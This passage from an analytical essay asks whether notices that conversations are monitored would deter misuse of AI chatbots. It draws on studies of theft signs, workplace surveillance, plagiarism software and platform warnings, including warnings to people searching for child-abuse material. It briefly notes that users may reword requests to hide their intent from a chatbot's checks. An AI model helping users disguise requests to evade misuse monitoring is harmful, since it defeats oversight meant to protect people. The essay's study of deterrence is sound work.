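The university had almost the same number of bicycle thefts as before, and Nettle and colleagues conclude that the signs mostly moved thieves to other places. Excluding the three places with signs, the places where thieves had struck the year before had 30 thefts, compared with 31 previously. Another 21 thefts happened at 14 places that had had none the year before, many of them within a few hundred metres of the signs, so the thieves seem to have looked for new racks.

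Bicycle theft in England and Wales rose by about 6 percent over roughly the same period. If the campus had followed the national trend, it would have had about 74 thefts instead of 68. The signs may have prevented a few thefts, but a difference of six is well within normal year-to-year variation.

Displacement also inflates the usual measure of success. For the Newcastle figures, the formula used for cameras gives (39 × 51) / (15 × 31), or 4.28, which is higher than the best result in an earlier review of 41 camera schemes. But as Nettle and colleagues point out, every theft that moves from a signed rack to an unsigned one counts twice, once as a theft prevented and once as a theft in the comparison area. If thefts on the rest of the campus had stayed at 31, the ratio would have been 2.6.

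Part of the fall at the signed racks may also have been a return to normal after an unusually bad year. Those three places accounted for 56 percent of the campus's thefts in the year before the signs went up, compared with nearly half over the previous few years. Some decline was likely even without the signs, but a much smaller one than the drop to 15 thefts.

The effect did not wear off within the year. There were eight thefts at the signed racks in the first six months and seven in the second. This would suggest that thieves didn't get used to the signs if the same ones kept coming back, but most may have come only once and had no chance to get used to them. Nettle and colleagues did not know how many thieves there were, and a single gang changing its habits could have produced much of the result.

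Unlike the Newcastle study, a later trial used random assignment. Chernoff (2021), in *The new normal of web camera theft on campus during COVID-19*, randomly divided 104 classrooms at a university in Louisiana into two equal groups and put anti-theft signs in one group for a 16-week semester. Thieves took webcams from 5 of the 52 rooms with signs (10 percent) and 14 of the 52 without (27 percent), so theft was 2.8 times as likely without a sign. Chernoff writes that it was 3.42 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The result was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which tests only for a reduction in theft.

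The signs carried the campus police logo and a request not to leave belongings unattended and to keep an eye on classroom equipment, but no claim that anyone was watching. They may have deterred thieves, or prompted teachers to lock the room.

The signs in the trial may also have moved thefts elsewhere, as happened in Newcastle. Thieves took 19 webcams, 5 from rooms with signs and 14 from rooms without. Without any signs, an even split would have been nine or ten in each group. If the signs only moved four or five thefts to the unsigned rooms, they would have produced the same result without reducing the total. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because the unsigned rooms were just down the corridor.

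Signs can even help thieves. Chernoff cites interviews in which pickpockets said that people who walked past a sign warning of pickpockets would pat the pocket where they kept their valuables.

### The argument over pictures of eyes

Nettle and colleagues put eyes on their signs because of the claim that even a picture of eyes makes people behave better. Psychologists have argued about that claim for two decades, and much of the argument is about which experiments count.

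Nettle et al. (2013) pooled seven studies of a game in which players decide how much money to share with a stranger. Across 887 participants, images of eyes made people more likely to give something but did not increase the average gift. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen et al., 2017) reported two larger analyses that found no increase in either measure. According to The Psychologist, one covered 26 experiments with 2,700 people and the other covered 27 experiments with nearly 20,000.

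Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, replies that these were mostly the wrong experiments. Players in a laboratory game already know that a researcher is watching, so a picture of eyes adds little, and most of them are fairly generous to begin with. In his own best-known result, people paid more into a coffee room's honesty box when there was a picture of eyes on the wall than when there was a picture of flowers. He expects an effect only in real settings where people don't know they are in an experiment, few other people are around, and good behaviour is uncommon at the start.

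This point about what a failed replication can show is fair, but it makes the claim much narrower, and the field evidence is mixed. In *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, researchers dropped 540 letters in 13 Dutch neighbourhoods, some with eyes printed on the envelope. The people who found them did not know about the experiment, and the eyes made no significant difference to how many letters were returned.

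Studies of bad behaviour are more relevant to misuse than studies of generosity. The 35 percent reduction in antisocial behaviour mentioned earlier comes from *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (2019), in which Dear, Dutton and Fox pooled 15 experiments on littering, lying, theft and similar acts. They argue that a bad act harms a reputation more reliably than a generous one improves it, so images of eyes should deter bad acts better than they encourage generous ones.

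The 35 percent figure is a reduction in odds, although Dear and colleagues describe it as a reduction in risk. If 40 percent of people would normally drop litter, cutting the odds by 35 percent lowers that to about 30 percent, which is a quarter fewer people. The figure also comes from a model that assumes the true effect differs between settings, which gives small studies fairly large weight. A model that assumes one true effect everywhere, and so lets the largest studies dominate, gives a 12 percent reduction. The first model is more reasonable because the experiments differ so much, but the 35 percent estimate is not firm, since it depends heavily on the choice of model.

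The largest study in the set explains most of the gap, and the two sides interpret it in opposite ways. The charity Keep Britain Tidy put up posters with eyes and a warning to "thoughtless dog owners" at 240 sites. Dog fouling fell by roughly half, both at those sites and in the areas next to them. Nettle counts this as a success. Dear and colleagues use the neighbouring areas as a comparison group and find that fouling fell slightly less at the sites with posters. Nettle is right if dog owners who saw a poster behaved better for the rest of the walk, but fouling may instead have been falling everywhere that month, in which case the posters had no effect. Counts from more distant areas would help show which explanation is correct.

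Pictures of eyes alone probably have a small effect in some settings and none in many others. This dispute matters less for AI companies than it might seem, because the Newcastle signs and the dog posters also carried explicit warnings, and Dear and colleagues accept that the words or logos could have caused the effects. A monitoring notice uses only words, and unlike a picture of eyes, it can describe real monitoring.

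### From the bicycle rack to the text box

An AI service that scans each message with software and has people read what is flagged resembles a staffed camera control room. A company that only stores conversations until the police ask for them is closer to cameras that only record, which have no measurable effect on crime. A notice that conversations are checked for misuse should therefore deter more than a notice that they are recorded, provided that users believe it. The English control rooms suggest that even active checking may have limited effect, since reviewers who can only ban accounts that users easily replace have little more power to intervene than an operator dialling 999.

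The effect of coverage is also relevant to AI systems. Cameras reduced crime more when they covered more of an area, and gaps let people avoid being seen. An AI company can scan every message on its own service, so users can avoid its monitoring only by moving to another service. Nettle and colleagues suggest that the university might have had better results with signs at every bike rack. A notice shown to every user is similar, but it covers only one company's service.

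Other features of these studies have no equivalent in a chat. A thief has to enter a car park in person, and a guard can get there in two minutes. Someone typing at home may find it hard to imagine anyone turning up. But police have to identify the stranger whose face a camera records, while an AI company may already have a user's email address and payment details.

Private conversations with an AI system also have no bystanders. Everyone who parks a bicycle reads the sign above the rack, and some of them may then watch for thieves. Chernoff's signs asked people to do this. Any part of the effect that came from other people's vigilance will not transfer to AI systems.

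The bicycle owners reported thefts wherever they happened, partly because insurers required a crime number, so Nettle and colleagues could see that the thefts had moved. Victims of AI misuse often don't know that a chatbot was involved, let alone which one. A company that introduces a notice sees only its own service, as if the university had kept records only for the three racks with signs. The university would then have counted 39 thefts one year and 15 the next, and concluded that the signs had prevented 24.

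## Monitoring of employees and students

Monitoring deterred employees and students from breaking rules in some studies, but in others people who knew about the monitoring broke more rules. Monitoring should deter both groups better than it deters someone who can replace a banned chatbot account in ten minutes, because they have more to lose. An employer knows the name of everyone it monitors, and an employee has to find another job to get away from the monitoring, whereas a thief who saw the signs in Newcastle was anonymous and could walk to another bicycle rack. Students are in a similar position to employees.

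### Waiters and the weekly report

NCR, an American company, supplies restaurants with the computer systems that waiters use to enter orders. It also sells an add-on, Restaurant Guard, that searches the records for signs of theft. In the most common trick, the waiter transfers a drink that one customer has already paid for to the bill of a new customer who ordered the same drink, then keeps the extra payment. Other waiters refund a meal, or cancel it as a mistake, after the customer has paid. Each week, Restaurant Guard sends the manager a report of suspected thefts by each waiter.

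In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) examined records from 392 restaurants in five American chains between March 2010 and February 2012. Every restaurant installed theft-monitoring software during that time, on a date that depended mostly on the installation team's schedule, so they could compare restaurants that already had the software with others that were still waiting. NCR also ran the software on older records without showing managers the results. This gave a consistent count of theft before and after installation, which is harder to get with cameras.

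Identifiable theft fell by 22 percent, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The sums are small because the software flags only thefts that a waiter could not explain away. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third. Some of that growth may not be real, since not every restaurant had three months of data after installation, but there was no sign that the effect weakened over time. Three months is a short period for detecting such a decline, though, compared with the 11 years of data from Newark's cameras.

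Pierce and colleagues followed individual waiters to check whether theft had fallen because dishonest ones left. Theft per hour fell by about as much among waiters who stayed as it did overall. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave than others, but seldom within two weeks of a report to the manager, so most of them probably quit rather than got fired. The published version of *Cleaning House* (2015) also attributes the improvement mainly to changes in behaviour.

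The managers' responses to the reports are the most useful finding for anyone designing a monitoring notice. In interviews, a few said they had fired the waiters the software identified. Most were reluctant to, because training new staff is expensive and they would have had to replace a large share of their workers. Some avoided even confronting a suspect. Instead, most seem to have told staff about the software, in casual conversation or an announcement.

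Theft therefore fell without much formal punishment, but managers may have penalised thieves informally. After the installation, waiters with no record of theft gained an average of 2.25 working hours a week, while the hours of known thieves did not change. Managers may have been giving the extra shifts to people they trusted, without having to accuse anyone of theft.

Pierce and colleagues cannot say how much of the effect came from the announcements, because they did not choose which managers made them. Waiters who learned how the software worked could also have switched to thefts too small for it to flag, in which case identifiable theft would fall even if total theft did not.

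The sales figures make that explanation less likely. Recorded revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7 percent, and drink sales rose by 10.5 percent. Hiding the same thefts better would not have raised recorded sales. Pierce and colleagues think waiters made up for the lost income by selling more and earning larger tips, although ending thefts that the software could not detect would also have raised revenue. The revenue increase is more than 100 times the fall in identified theft, so managers may also have changed other things when the software arrived.

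The waiters could also legally earn back what they lost, but someone who wants to read a former partner's messages has no legal substitute, so that person may be harder to deter.

### A call centre that varied the risk

Deliberately varying the chance of getting caught is a sharper test of deterrence. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports such an experiment at an American telemarketing company. It involved 768 employees who phoned potential donors for a nonprofit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Employees could cheat by reporting donations that nobody had promised, and the researchers varied how closely the company monitored them.

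Nagin and colleagues found that a significant fraction of employees were "rational cheaters", who responded to the risk of being caught as Becker's model predicts. A substantial proportion of employees did not respond to the change in monitoring.

The people who did not respond could include some who would never invent a donation and others who would do it whatever the risk. Suppose that out of 100 employees, 60 never cheat, 10 always do, and 30 cheat only when checks are rare. More checks would cut the number of cheaters from 40 to 10, even though 70 employees behaved as before. If only 5 employees were sensitive to the risk and 35 always cheated, the number would fall from 40 to 35. A small responsive group could therefore have a large effect on misconduct or almost none.

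Most chatbot users probably never attempt serious misuse, so any effect a notice has on them would mainly be to discourage legitimate use. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a similar problem for employers, whose monitoring may deter cheats but lower everyone else's morale and motivation.

### When monitored people cheat more

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) began with a survey of more than 100 American employees. Monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could easily be because employers with badly behaved staff have more reason to monitor them. Thiel and colleagues accept that the survey shows only a correlation.

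They then ran an experiment with 200 American employees. They gave everyone a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they would be working under electronic surveillance. Those told about the surveillance were more likely to cheat. This is strong evidence against the idea that telling people about monitoring can only improve their behaviour.

Their explanation is that monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility for their actions. An employee who normally polices himself may unconsciously come to see this as the supervisor's job. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour.

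The basic model from the start can accommodate this if it includes guilt. A person then cheats if

b > (p × s) + g

where g is the guilt they expect to feel. Suppose cheating is worth 100 to an employee. Without monitoring, the expected punishment is 20 and the guilt 90, so he stays honest. Monitoring raises the expected punishment to 40, but if it also lowers the guilt to 50, the total is only 90 and he cheats. Had the monitoring raised the expected punishment to 60, the total would have been 110 and he would have stayed honest even with the weaker conscience.

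The evidence that surveillance affects cheating comes from the experiment, but the evidence about responsibility comes from questionnaires. Thiel and colleagues did not randomly assign feelings of responsibility, and people who cheat have a motive to blame somebody else. The participants were also doing tasks for researchers rather than for their own employers, so they would not have lost a job if they were caught. In the terms of the example, the experiment may have lowered g without raising p × s by much.

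Thiel and colleagues make an exception for monitoring that targets a specific offence and brings a quick response, and they cite theft by restaurant workers as a case where it can work. Their example of a quick response is a shop worker who knows he will lose his job if a camera catches him stealing. The restaurant managers seldom fired workers for stealing, so monitoring may work without so severe a penalty.

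Another team led by Thiel offers a different explanation. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies of supervisors and their staff. When supervisors used monitoring to control people, performance fell and misconduct rose. Thiel and McClean contrast this with supervisors who used the data to give feedback that helped employees develop. In *Trouble with big brother* (2023), they attributed the harm to a damaged relationship between employee and supervisor.

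That second explanation does not apply well to chatbots, whose users have no personal relationship with the company's reviewers. The first might apply better. If a company says it checks conversations for misuse and the chatbot answers a dubious request anyway, the user may take the answer as permission. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was using a chatbot.

### Seventy samples of monitored workers

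*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 70 samples from studies of electronic monitoring at work. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, 1 means a perfect positive one, and a negative correlation means the outcome was lower where there was monitoring.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
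|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These correlations are small. If an employer monitored half of its staff, and half of all staff broke a rule in a given month, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that 54.5 percent of monitored employees broke a rule, compared with 45.5 percent of unmonitored employees.

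The rule-breaking result also has several weaknesses. Siegel and colleagues had not planned to look at rule-breaking and added it at a reviewer's suggestion. Only one of the studies took place in a laboratory, so most of this evidence probably has the same problem as Thiel's survey, which is that misconduct may have led to the monitoring. The pooled data include an earlier study by Thiel's team, so they do not independently support that team's findings.

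The meta-analysis measured rule-breaking only through employees' reports about themselves or their co-workers, so it leaves out evidence like the restaurants' transaction records. Those records cover one kind of theft, whereas the questionnaires also covered things like browsing the internet at work. Both results could be right if monitoring reduces the offence it targets but makes people less conscientious in general.

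The correlation also varies a lot around this average. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation has a standard deviation of 0.16 between studies. If it is normally distributed, monitoring would be associated with less rule-breaking in more than a quarter of settings. They had too few studies to identify those settings.

The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies, where people are usually monitored for about an hour. A short trial of a monitoring notice could miss stress that builds up over months.

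Monitoring was also more strongly correlated with stress in studies where the system gave employees feedback (0.27) than in studies where it did not (−0.02). This is a reason for caution about Christakis's proposal to tell chatbot users when a conversation goes to a reviewer, since such messages could make the monitoring more stressful. The comparison is only suggestive, because workplaces that give feedback may be more stressful in other ways, and much of the feedback concerned performance rather than misconduct.

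People seem to feel better about monitoring when organisations are open about it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found more positive attitudes where organisations monitored more transparently and less invasively. Thiel and Bonner's article cites a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70 percent. Neither finding shows that openness reduces misconduct, because an employee can accept monitoring and still steal.

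### Students and plagiarism software

Teachers can warn students that software will compare their essays with other texts. *Is there an effective approach to deterring students from plagiarizing?* (Bilić-Zulle, Ažman and colleagues, 2008) concluded that such software, together with penalties, had deterred Croatian medical students from plagiarizing. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), a paper on warnings about AI-text detection, reports that the students' plagiarism rate fell from 21 percent to 2 percent across successive cohorts.

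Tabach also describes a 2010 study by Batane at the University of Botswana, in which a warning about the detection program Turnitin reduced plagiarism from 20.5 percent to 16.2 percent. The drops were largest among the most blatant cases. This looks like restrictive deterrence, since a student who copies two paragraphs instead of ten is being more careful but still plagiarizing.

The Croatian rate fell by about 90 percent and the Botswanan rate by about 21 percent. The students, universities and essays differed, so the penalties may not explain the gap, although such an effect would fit the theory. The Croatian teachers also changed more than one thing. In an earlier conference paper, *Deterring plagiarism among students using plagiarism detection software*, the same team set out to evaluate both detection software and an explicit warning that plagiarism was prohibited.

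Comparing one year's students with the next has further problems. The later students may already have been more honest, or had an essay topic with less material to copy. Part of the fall could also be a return to normal after a bad year, as at the Newcastle bicycle racks. Pierce and colleagues could rule out much of this by looking at restaurants still waiting for the software, but a simple before-and-after comparison has no such group.

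The software also counts only the copying it can recognise. A student who rewords a borrowed article, or pays someone to write the essay, lowers the measured rate just as much as one who does the work. The warning gives students a reason to hide their cheating in these ways. In the restaurant study, sales figures provided a partial check on concealment, but there is no similar check for essays.

It is also hard to tell whether announcing exam proctoring, in which a person or a webcam watches students during a test, deters cheating. If marks fall after a university announces proctoring, students may have cheated less, but honest students may also have done worse because being watched made them nervous. Even a real fall in cheating would not show that the announcement deterred anyone, because a proctor can stop a student who has already picked up a phone. To isolate the announcement's effect,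 a university would have to proctor everyone in the same way and tell only some of them beforehand.

### Consequences, fairness and clear rules

The waiters knew that a report naming them would reach the person who decided their shifts. Thiel and Bonner's participants were told they were under surveillance but faced no comparable threat to their livelihoods. That difference may explain much of the conflict between the two results, and it fits Nagin's finding that certainty matters more than severity.

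Most chatbot users are more like Thiel and Bonner's participants, but an employee who uses a chatbot through a work account is more like the waiters, at least if the employer can see the conversations. Telling that employee "your manager receives a weekly report of flagged conversations" would probably deter misuse more than telling them that the chatbot's maker may review their conversations.

Fairness depends partly on accuracy. NCR designed its software to avoid flagging honest waiters, even if that meant missing many thefts, so they had little to fear from it. An AI company that wants to catch every dangerous conversation has to accept more false alarms, and any resulting wrongful bans would weaken deterrence for the reasons Polinsky and Shavell give.

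Fairness also depends on how the authority treats people in general. Thiel and Bonner's team varied how respectfully the experiment's administrator behaved and whether participants received the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored participants cheated less when they felt fairly treated. The team attributes this to a stronger sense of responsibility, but a person who has just lost a promised reward may also cheat to get even. In either case, a company that bans a paying customer without an explanation or a refund may give that person a reason to misuse their next account.

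People also need to know what the rule is. Tabach points out that students who hear about plagiarism software know exactly what to avoid, which is copying text. Siegel and colleagues left out studies of electronic hand-washing monitoring in hospitals because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour. Their averages are therefore weak evidence about monitoring that enforces one simple rule, which may be where monitoring works best.

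Explaining the rule may sometimes account for much of the reduction in misconduct. In an American field experiment, a 15-minute online tutorial on what plagiarism is and how to avoid it reduced plagiarism by as much as 65 percent, according to Campus Technology's *Plagiarism Deterred Through Information, Not Threats* (2010). Some of the students had presumably been breaking a rule they did not understand.

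A notice beside a text box has room for only a sentence or two, much less than a 15-minute lesson, but it could still help someone who misuses a chatbot out of ignorance. A landlord who asks for an advert that turns away families with children may not know that this is generally illegal in the United States, and might stop if the notice mentioned housing discrimination. Such information is less likely to stop a man who wants to put hidden tracking software on his former partner's phone, because he already knows that she has not agreed to it.

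## Warnings and rule notices on online platforms

The messages websites have tested resemble a notice inside a chatbot much more closely than a camera or a weekly report to a manager does. People read these messages on a screen, usually alone, and can leave for another site within seconds.

These messages differ in who sees them and when. A standing notice shows everyone the rules, whatever they are doing. An account warning goes to one account because of what its owner has done or seems likely to do. A triggered message appears when someone tries something the site's software flags as a possible violation. The man in the earlier example might see "staff may review conversations" under the text box every day, get an email warning about his account, or see a message just after he asks how to hide tracking software on a phone.

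### Rules at the top of the page

Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, describes an experiment on r/science, a Reddit forum that had 13.5 million subscribers. The experiment ran for 29 days and covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Only some of the discussions opened with a notice. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and added, "Our 1,200 moderators encourage respectful discussion." It was therefore both a statement of the rules and a monitoring notice.

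A newcomer's comment had a 52.5 percent chance of complying with the rules in discussions without the notice, and a chance about 8 percentage points higher in discussions with it. The moderators had arranged not to know which discussions carried the notice, so they can't have judged those discussions more leniently.

The notice also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70 percent on average. Suppose newcomers would have written 100 comments without the notice, of which moderators would have removed about 48. With the notice, they write 170, and moderators remove about 66. The forum gets twice as many acceptable comments but also more unacceptable ones. Matias notes that the total number of removals may have risen. If so, a forum that looked only at that total would have thought the notice had backfired.

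This increase in participation is the opposite of a chilling effect. People may have joined in because the notice led them to expect protection from other commenters. A notice in a private chatbot conversation can't offer that protection, because there are no other commenters.

Matias also can't tell whether the same people behaved better or different people chose to comment. If the notice stops someone from posting a joke, the compliance rate rises whether that person leaves or writes something serious instead. The difference hardly matters for the forum, but an AI company would want to know whether the people who left had gone elsewhere.

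Other standing messages have had less effect. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people one of seven messages, or none, as they entered a simulated social media feed. The messages appealed to social norms, personal norms, empathy or reputation, or encouraged people to calm down or think. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Unlike these messages, the r/science notice named the forbidden behaviour and what would happen to it, which may be why it worked. But the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

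### Warnings to particular accounts

An account warning tells a user that someone has noticed them in particular. In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested such warnings on Twitter in summer 2020, partly because banning people can send them to more radical platforms. They waited for Twitter to suspend users who had posted hateful language, then examined those users' followers and found 4,327 who used hateful words in at least 3 percent of their tweets.

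The researchers randomly divided these followers into seven groups. Members of six groups received a public tweet saying that Twitter had suspended someone they followed, apparently for hateful language, and that the same could happen to them. The seventh group received nothing.

Over the next week, the warnings reduced the hateful share of people's tweets by about 10 percent, from roughly 7 percent to 6.3 percent. For someone who tweets eight times a day, that is 3.5 hateful tweets in the week instead of 3.9. Yildirim and colleagues found no effect from a single warning after that week. They identified hateful tweets from a list of words, so anyone who switched to words not on the list would have looked deterred.

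Everyone in the experiment, including the unwarned group, followed someone Twitter had just suspended. The 10 percent is therefore the effect of the warning on top of any effect of the suspension itself. It may not apply to a service that rarely punishes users, or whose users never hear about punishments. Chatbot users don't follow one another, so they would not normally notice when another user is banned.

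The warnings came from accounts the researchers had created, each with about 100 followers. A warning from Twitter itself might have had more effect, since Twitter could carry out the threat, but it might also have caused resentment. Yildirim and colleagues saw no sign that their tweets made anyone more hateful, but they caution that people may react differently to a warning from a large company.

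The six messages varied in how much they emphasized what users would lose if suspended, the credibility of the threat and the legitimacy of the sender. The two that stressed the loss did least, and neither had a statistically significant effect. This fits Nagin's conclusion that more severe punishment adds little deterrence. But the differences between messages were small, and Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than by frightening them.

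A Japanese trial found an effect that lasted much longer, but only among women. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) describes the trial, which ran on Pigg Party, an app where players chat through cartoon avatars. Most players are female and most are teenagers. Each day, software predicted which players were most likely to commit or suffer violations linked to sexual grooming, such as asking for sexual photos or arranging to meet. Between February and June 2022, the app sent a message to up to 200 of these players a day and sent none to a similar group. More than 24,000 players took part.

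The message said that the player was using the app in a similar way to people who had got into trouble before. It then gave three rules: not to share or request contact details, not to arrange to meet, and not to send pictures of themselves.

Warned women were 22 percent less likely than unwarned women to commit a violation in the first two weeks. The reduction was between 11 and 16 percent over the following ten weeks, and after that it was no longer statistically significant. Warned men were 11 percent less likely than unwarned men to commit a violation in the first two weeks, but that could have been chance (p = 0.09), and later estimates for men varied around zero.

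Much of the improvement among women may have come from self-protection rather than deterrence. If an adult persuades a girl to send him a photo, she has broken the rules even though she is the victim. The women who received the message also used the app slightly less at night, when most violations happen, and suffered fewer violations in its public chat rooms. Takano and colleagues point out that sexual predators are more often men, so deterring men matters most, and the trial found no clear effect on them.

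This was a weak test of whether threats deter people, though. The software could not distinguish predators from potential victims, so everyone got the same friendly wording, which accused nobody and mentioned no penalty.

Pigg Party tells every user at the start of their first conversation that the company monitors what they write. Both groups had therefore seen this notice before the trial began, so its own effect is unknown. The results for women suggest, however, that a personal message can have an effect beyond that of the notice.

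Repeating the message did not clearly help. For four weeks, women who received it twice were about a third less likely to commit a violation, but the effect then disappeared. Women who received it three times showed no significant improvement. They may have got used to the message, or the software may have kept selecting the players who were hardest to influence.

### Messages that appear during an attempt

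Twitter ran a larger experiment in early 2021 that avoids this ambiguity. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, studied a prompt that appeared when users tried to post a reply that software classified as offensive. It showed them the draft again and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. The prompt did not threaten punishment. Two of the three researchers worked for Twitter.

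People sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22 percent and cancelled 9 percent. Over six weeks, the 109,501 users eligible for prompts sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4 percent fewer than the 6.2 in a control group of about the same size. That drop is much smaller than the 31 percent of prompted replies that were revised or cancelled. Some of the revised replies were presumably still offensive, and Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day, which meant that many offensive replies were sent without a prompt.

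The total number of replies did not fall, so there was no sign that the prompt discouraged ordinary conversation. Annotators had earlier checked a sample of flagged replies and agreed that 95 percent were toxic. A less accurate system would interrupt more innocent people and might affect them differently.

The same users became more likely to send a reply unchanged each time they saw the prompt. Frequent offenders responded to their first prompt about as well as everyone else did, so Katsaros and colleagues can rule out that the effect only seemed to fade because the worst offenders saw the prompt most often. This is fairly direct evidence that deterrence decays, or at least that people get used to an interruption.

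The finding that 22 percent revised their replies would be less encouraging on a chatbot than on Twitter. Rewriting an insult as a polite disagreement removes the harm, but someone who rewords a question to a chatbot may only be hiding their intent. A company that tested a similar prompt would have to check whether people had changed what they wanted or only how they asked for it.

Researchers have also tested warnings against more serious conduct. They can't offer people illegal images, so for *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access “Barely Legal” Pornography*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) advertised a fake pornography site called "Just Barely Legal" instead. They placed this bait, known as a honeypot, on a working fitness website they had built and promoted to Australian men aged 18 to 30.

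The 419 people who clicked on the advert did not know they were in an experiment. Some went straight to the fake site's landing page, while others first saw one of four warnings. CrimeSolutions gives the wording of each.

| Warning (shortened) | People | Share who tried to enter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 73% |
| Material may lead users to become aroused by children | 74 | 51–62% |
| People shown may feel long-term distress | 65 | 51–62% |
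| Police may obtain IP addresses to track users | 81 | 51% |
| Viewing may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |

The two warnings about police or the law deterred people most. Even with the less effective of the two warnings about harm, 62 percent of people continued, well below the 73 percent who continued without a warning. But the groups were small enough that the differences between the four warnings could be due to chance.

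The experiment also can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the interruption, because no group saw a neutral screen. People who saw a warning had to click past it and then click "enter" again on the landing page, while unwarned people clicked only once. If one person in ten gives up at any extra screen, a blank page would have cut the 73 percent to about 66 percent. Every warning also began by telling people that the women on the site might look younger than they were, so the threat never appeared alone.

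"Barely legal" pornography is also usually lawful, and people with a weak interest in it may be easier to deter than people searching for images of abuse. The researchers measured only one attempt, and anyone who closed the page could have found a real site of the same kind soon afterward.

Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, used the same fitness site to advertise free pornography to men willing to upload sexual images of a woman. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and carried the endorsement of Australia's online safety regulator. Of those who saw no warning, 60 percent tried to continue, compared with 43 percent of those who saw the text warning and 38 percent of those who saw the text with a nine-second animation in which a man uploads an image and is arrested.

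### Four million warnings on Pornhub

The most extensive record of people searching for illegal material on an ordinary website comes from Pornhub in Britain. From February 2021, the site showed a warning to anyone whose search contained a term associated with child sexual abuse material. The warning referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022, the site added a chatbot with prewritten replies that also referred them to the service. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) assessed the project for the organisations involved.

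They report 4,400,960 warnings up to August 2023. Over roughly two years of data, the proportion of searches that triggered a warning fell significantly. They conclude that the project deterred people, but accept that other factors may have contributed to the fall.

| Month | What the site showed | Searches triggering a warning, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning | 101 |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 80 |
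| July 2023 | Warning, with the chatbot switched off | 88 |

The study's other main finding is about repeated searches. About 2.18 million sessions between May 2022 and April 2023 included at least one warning, and 82 percent of those included only one. In 5,637 sessions, about a quarter of 1 percent, people kept searching for such material despite repeated warnings.

These results are encouraging, but they don't establish how much the warning achieved. The data begin almost five months after the warning first appeared, so we can't compare searches before and after it. If searches were already falling, the warning may have had nothing to do with the trend. It may also have had most of its effect in its first weeks, which the data don't cover.

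The chatbot's effect is also uncertain. The site changed the wording of the warning in May and June 2023, just before it switched the chatbot off, so the higher figure for that July could have several causes. When the chatbot came back in August, the rate did not differ significantly from the rate before the chatbot existed. Scanlan and colleagues caution that this last period was short.

The 82 percent figure is a share of sessions rather than people, and a session covers only the history that one browser keeps on one device. If a man searched for abuse material once an evening for five evenings, each time in a new private window, the data would show five sessions with one warning each, as if five people had stopped. Scanlan and colleagues say that many sessions probably belong to repeat users, but that they can't measure how many. Some people would also have searched only once without any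 warning, especially since some of the trigger terms were ambiguous.

Even the number of warnings is uncertain. The total of 4.4 million includes a count of 2.19 million for the period with the chatbot, which came from Aylo, the company that runs Pornhub. The Internet Watch Foundation, which operated the chatbot, counted 2.77 million for the same period, which would bring the total to nearly 5 million. Another Aylo dataset recorded 2.79 million in only twelve months of that period.

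The response to the offer of help was small and weakened over time. People asked the chatbot for information about Stop It Now 1,656 times and clicked through to its website 490 times, or about once for every 5,600 times the chatbot appeared. The helpline identified 46 people who had probably come from the project. Requests for information fell faster than the number of warnings did, most sharply after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suspect that the same people kept seeing the same message and stopped paying attention to it.

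The data also didn't cover other websites. A user may have taken the warning to mean that Pornhub did not have what he wanted, and searched elsewhere. That would reduce searches on Pornhub even if he was not afraid of getting caught. People whose first action on the site was a search that triggered the warning did not usually leave straight away, and went on to watch about as many videos as other users. Some may have settled for lawful pornography, much as the restaurant waiters replaced stolen money with tips, but there is no data on what else they opened.

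### Men who carried on

Interviews with offenders can fill in some of what website data leave out. *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* (Bailey, Allen and colleagues, 2022) analyzes interviews with 20 men whom British police had investigated for accessing indecent images of children. Twelve had convictions, and eight had been arrested but not convicted.

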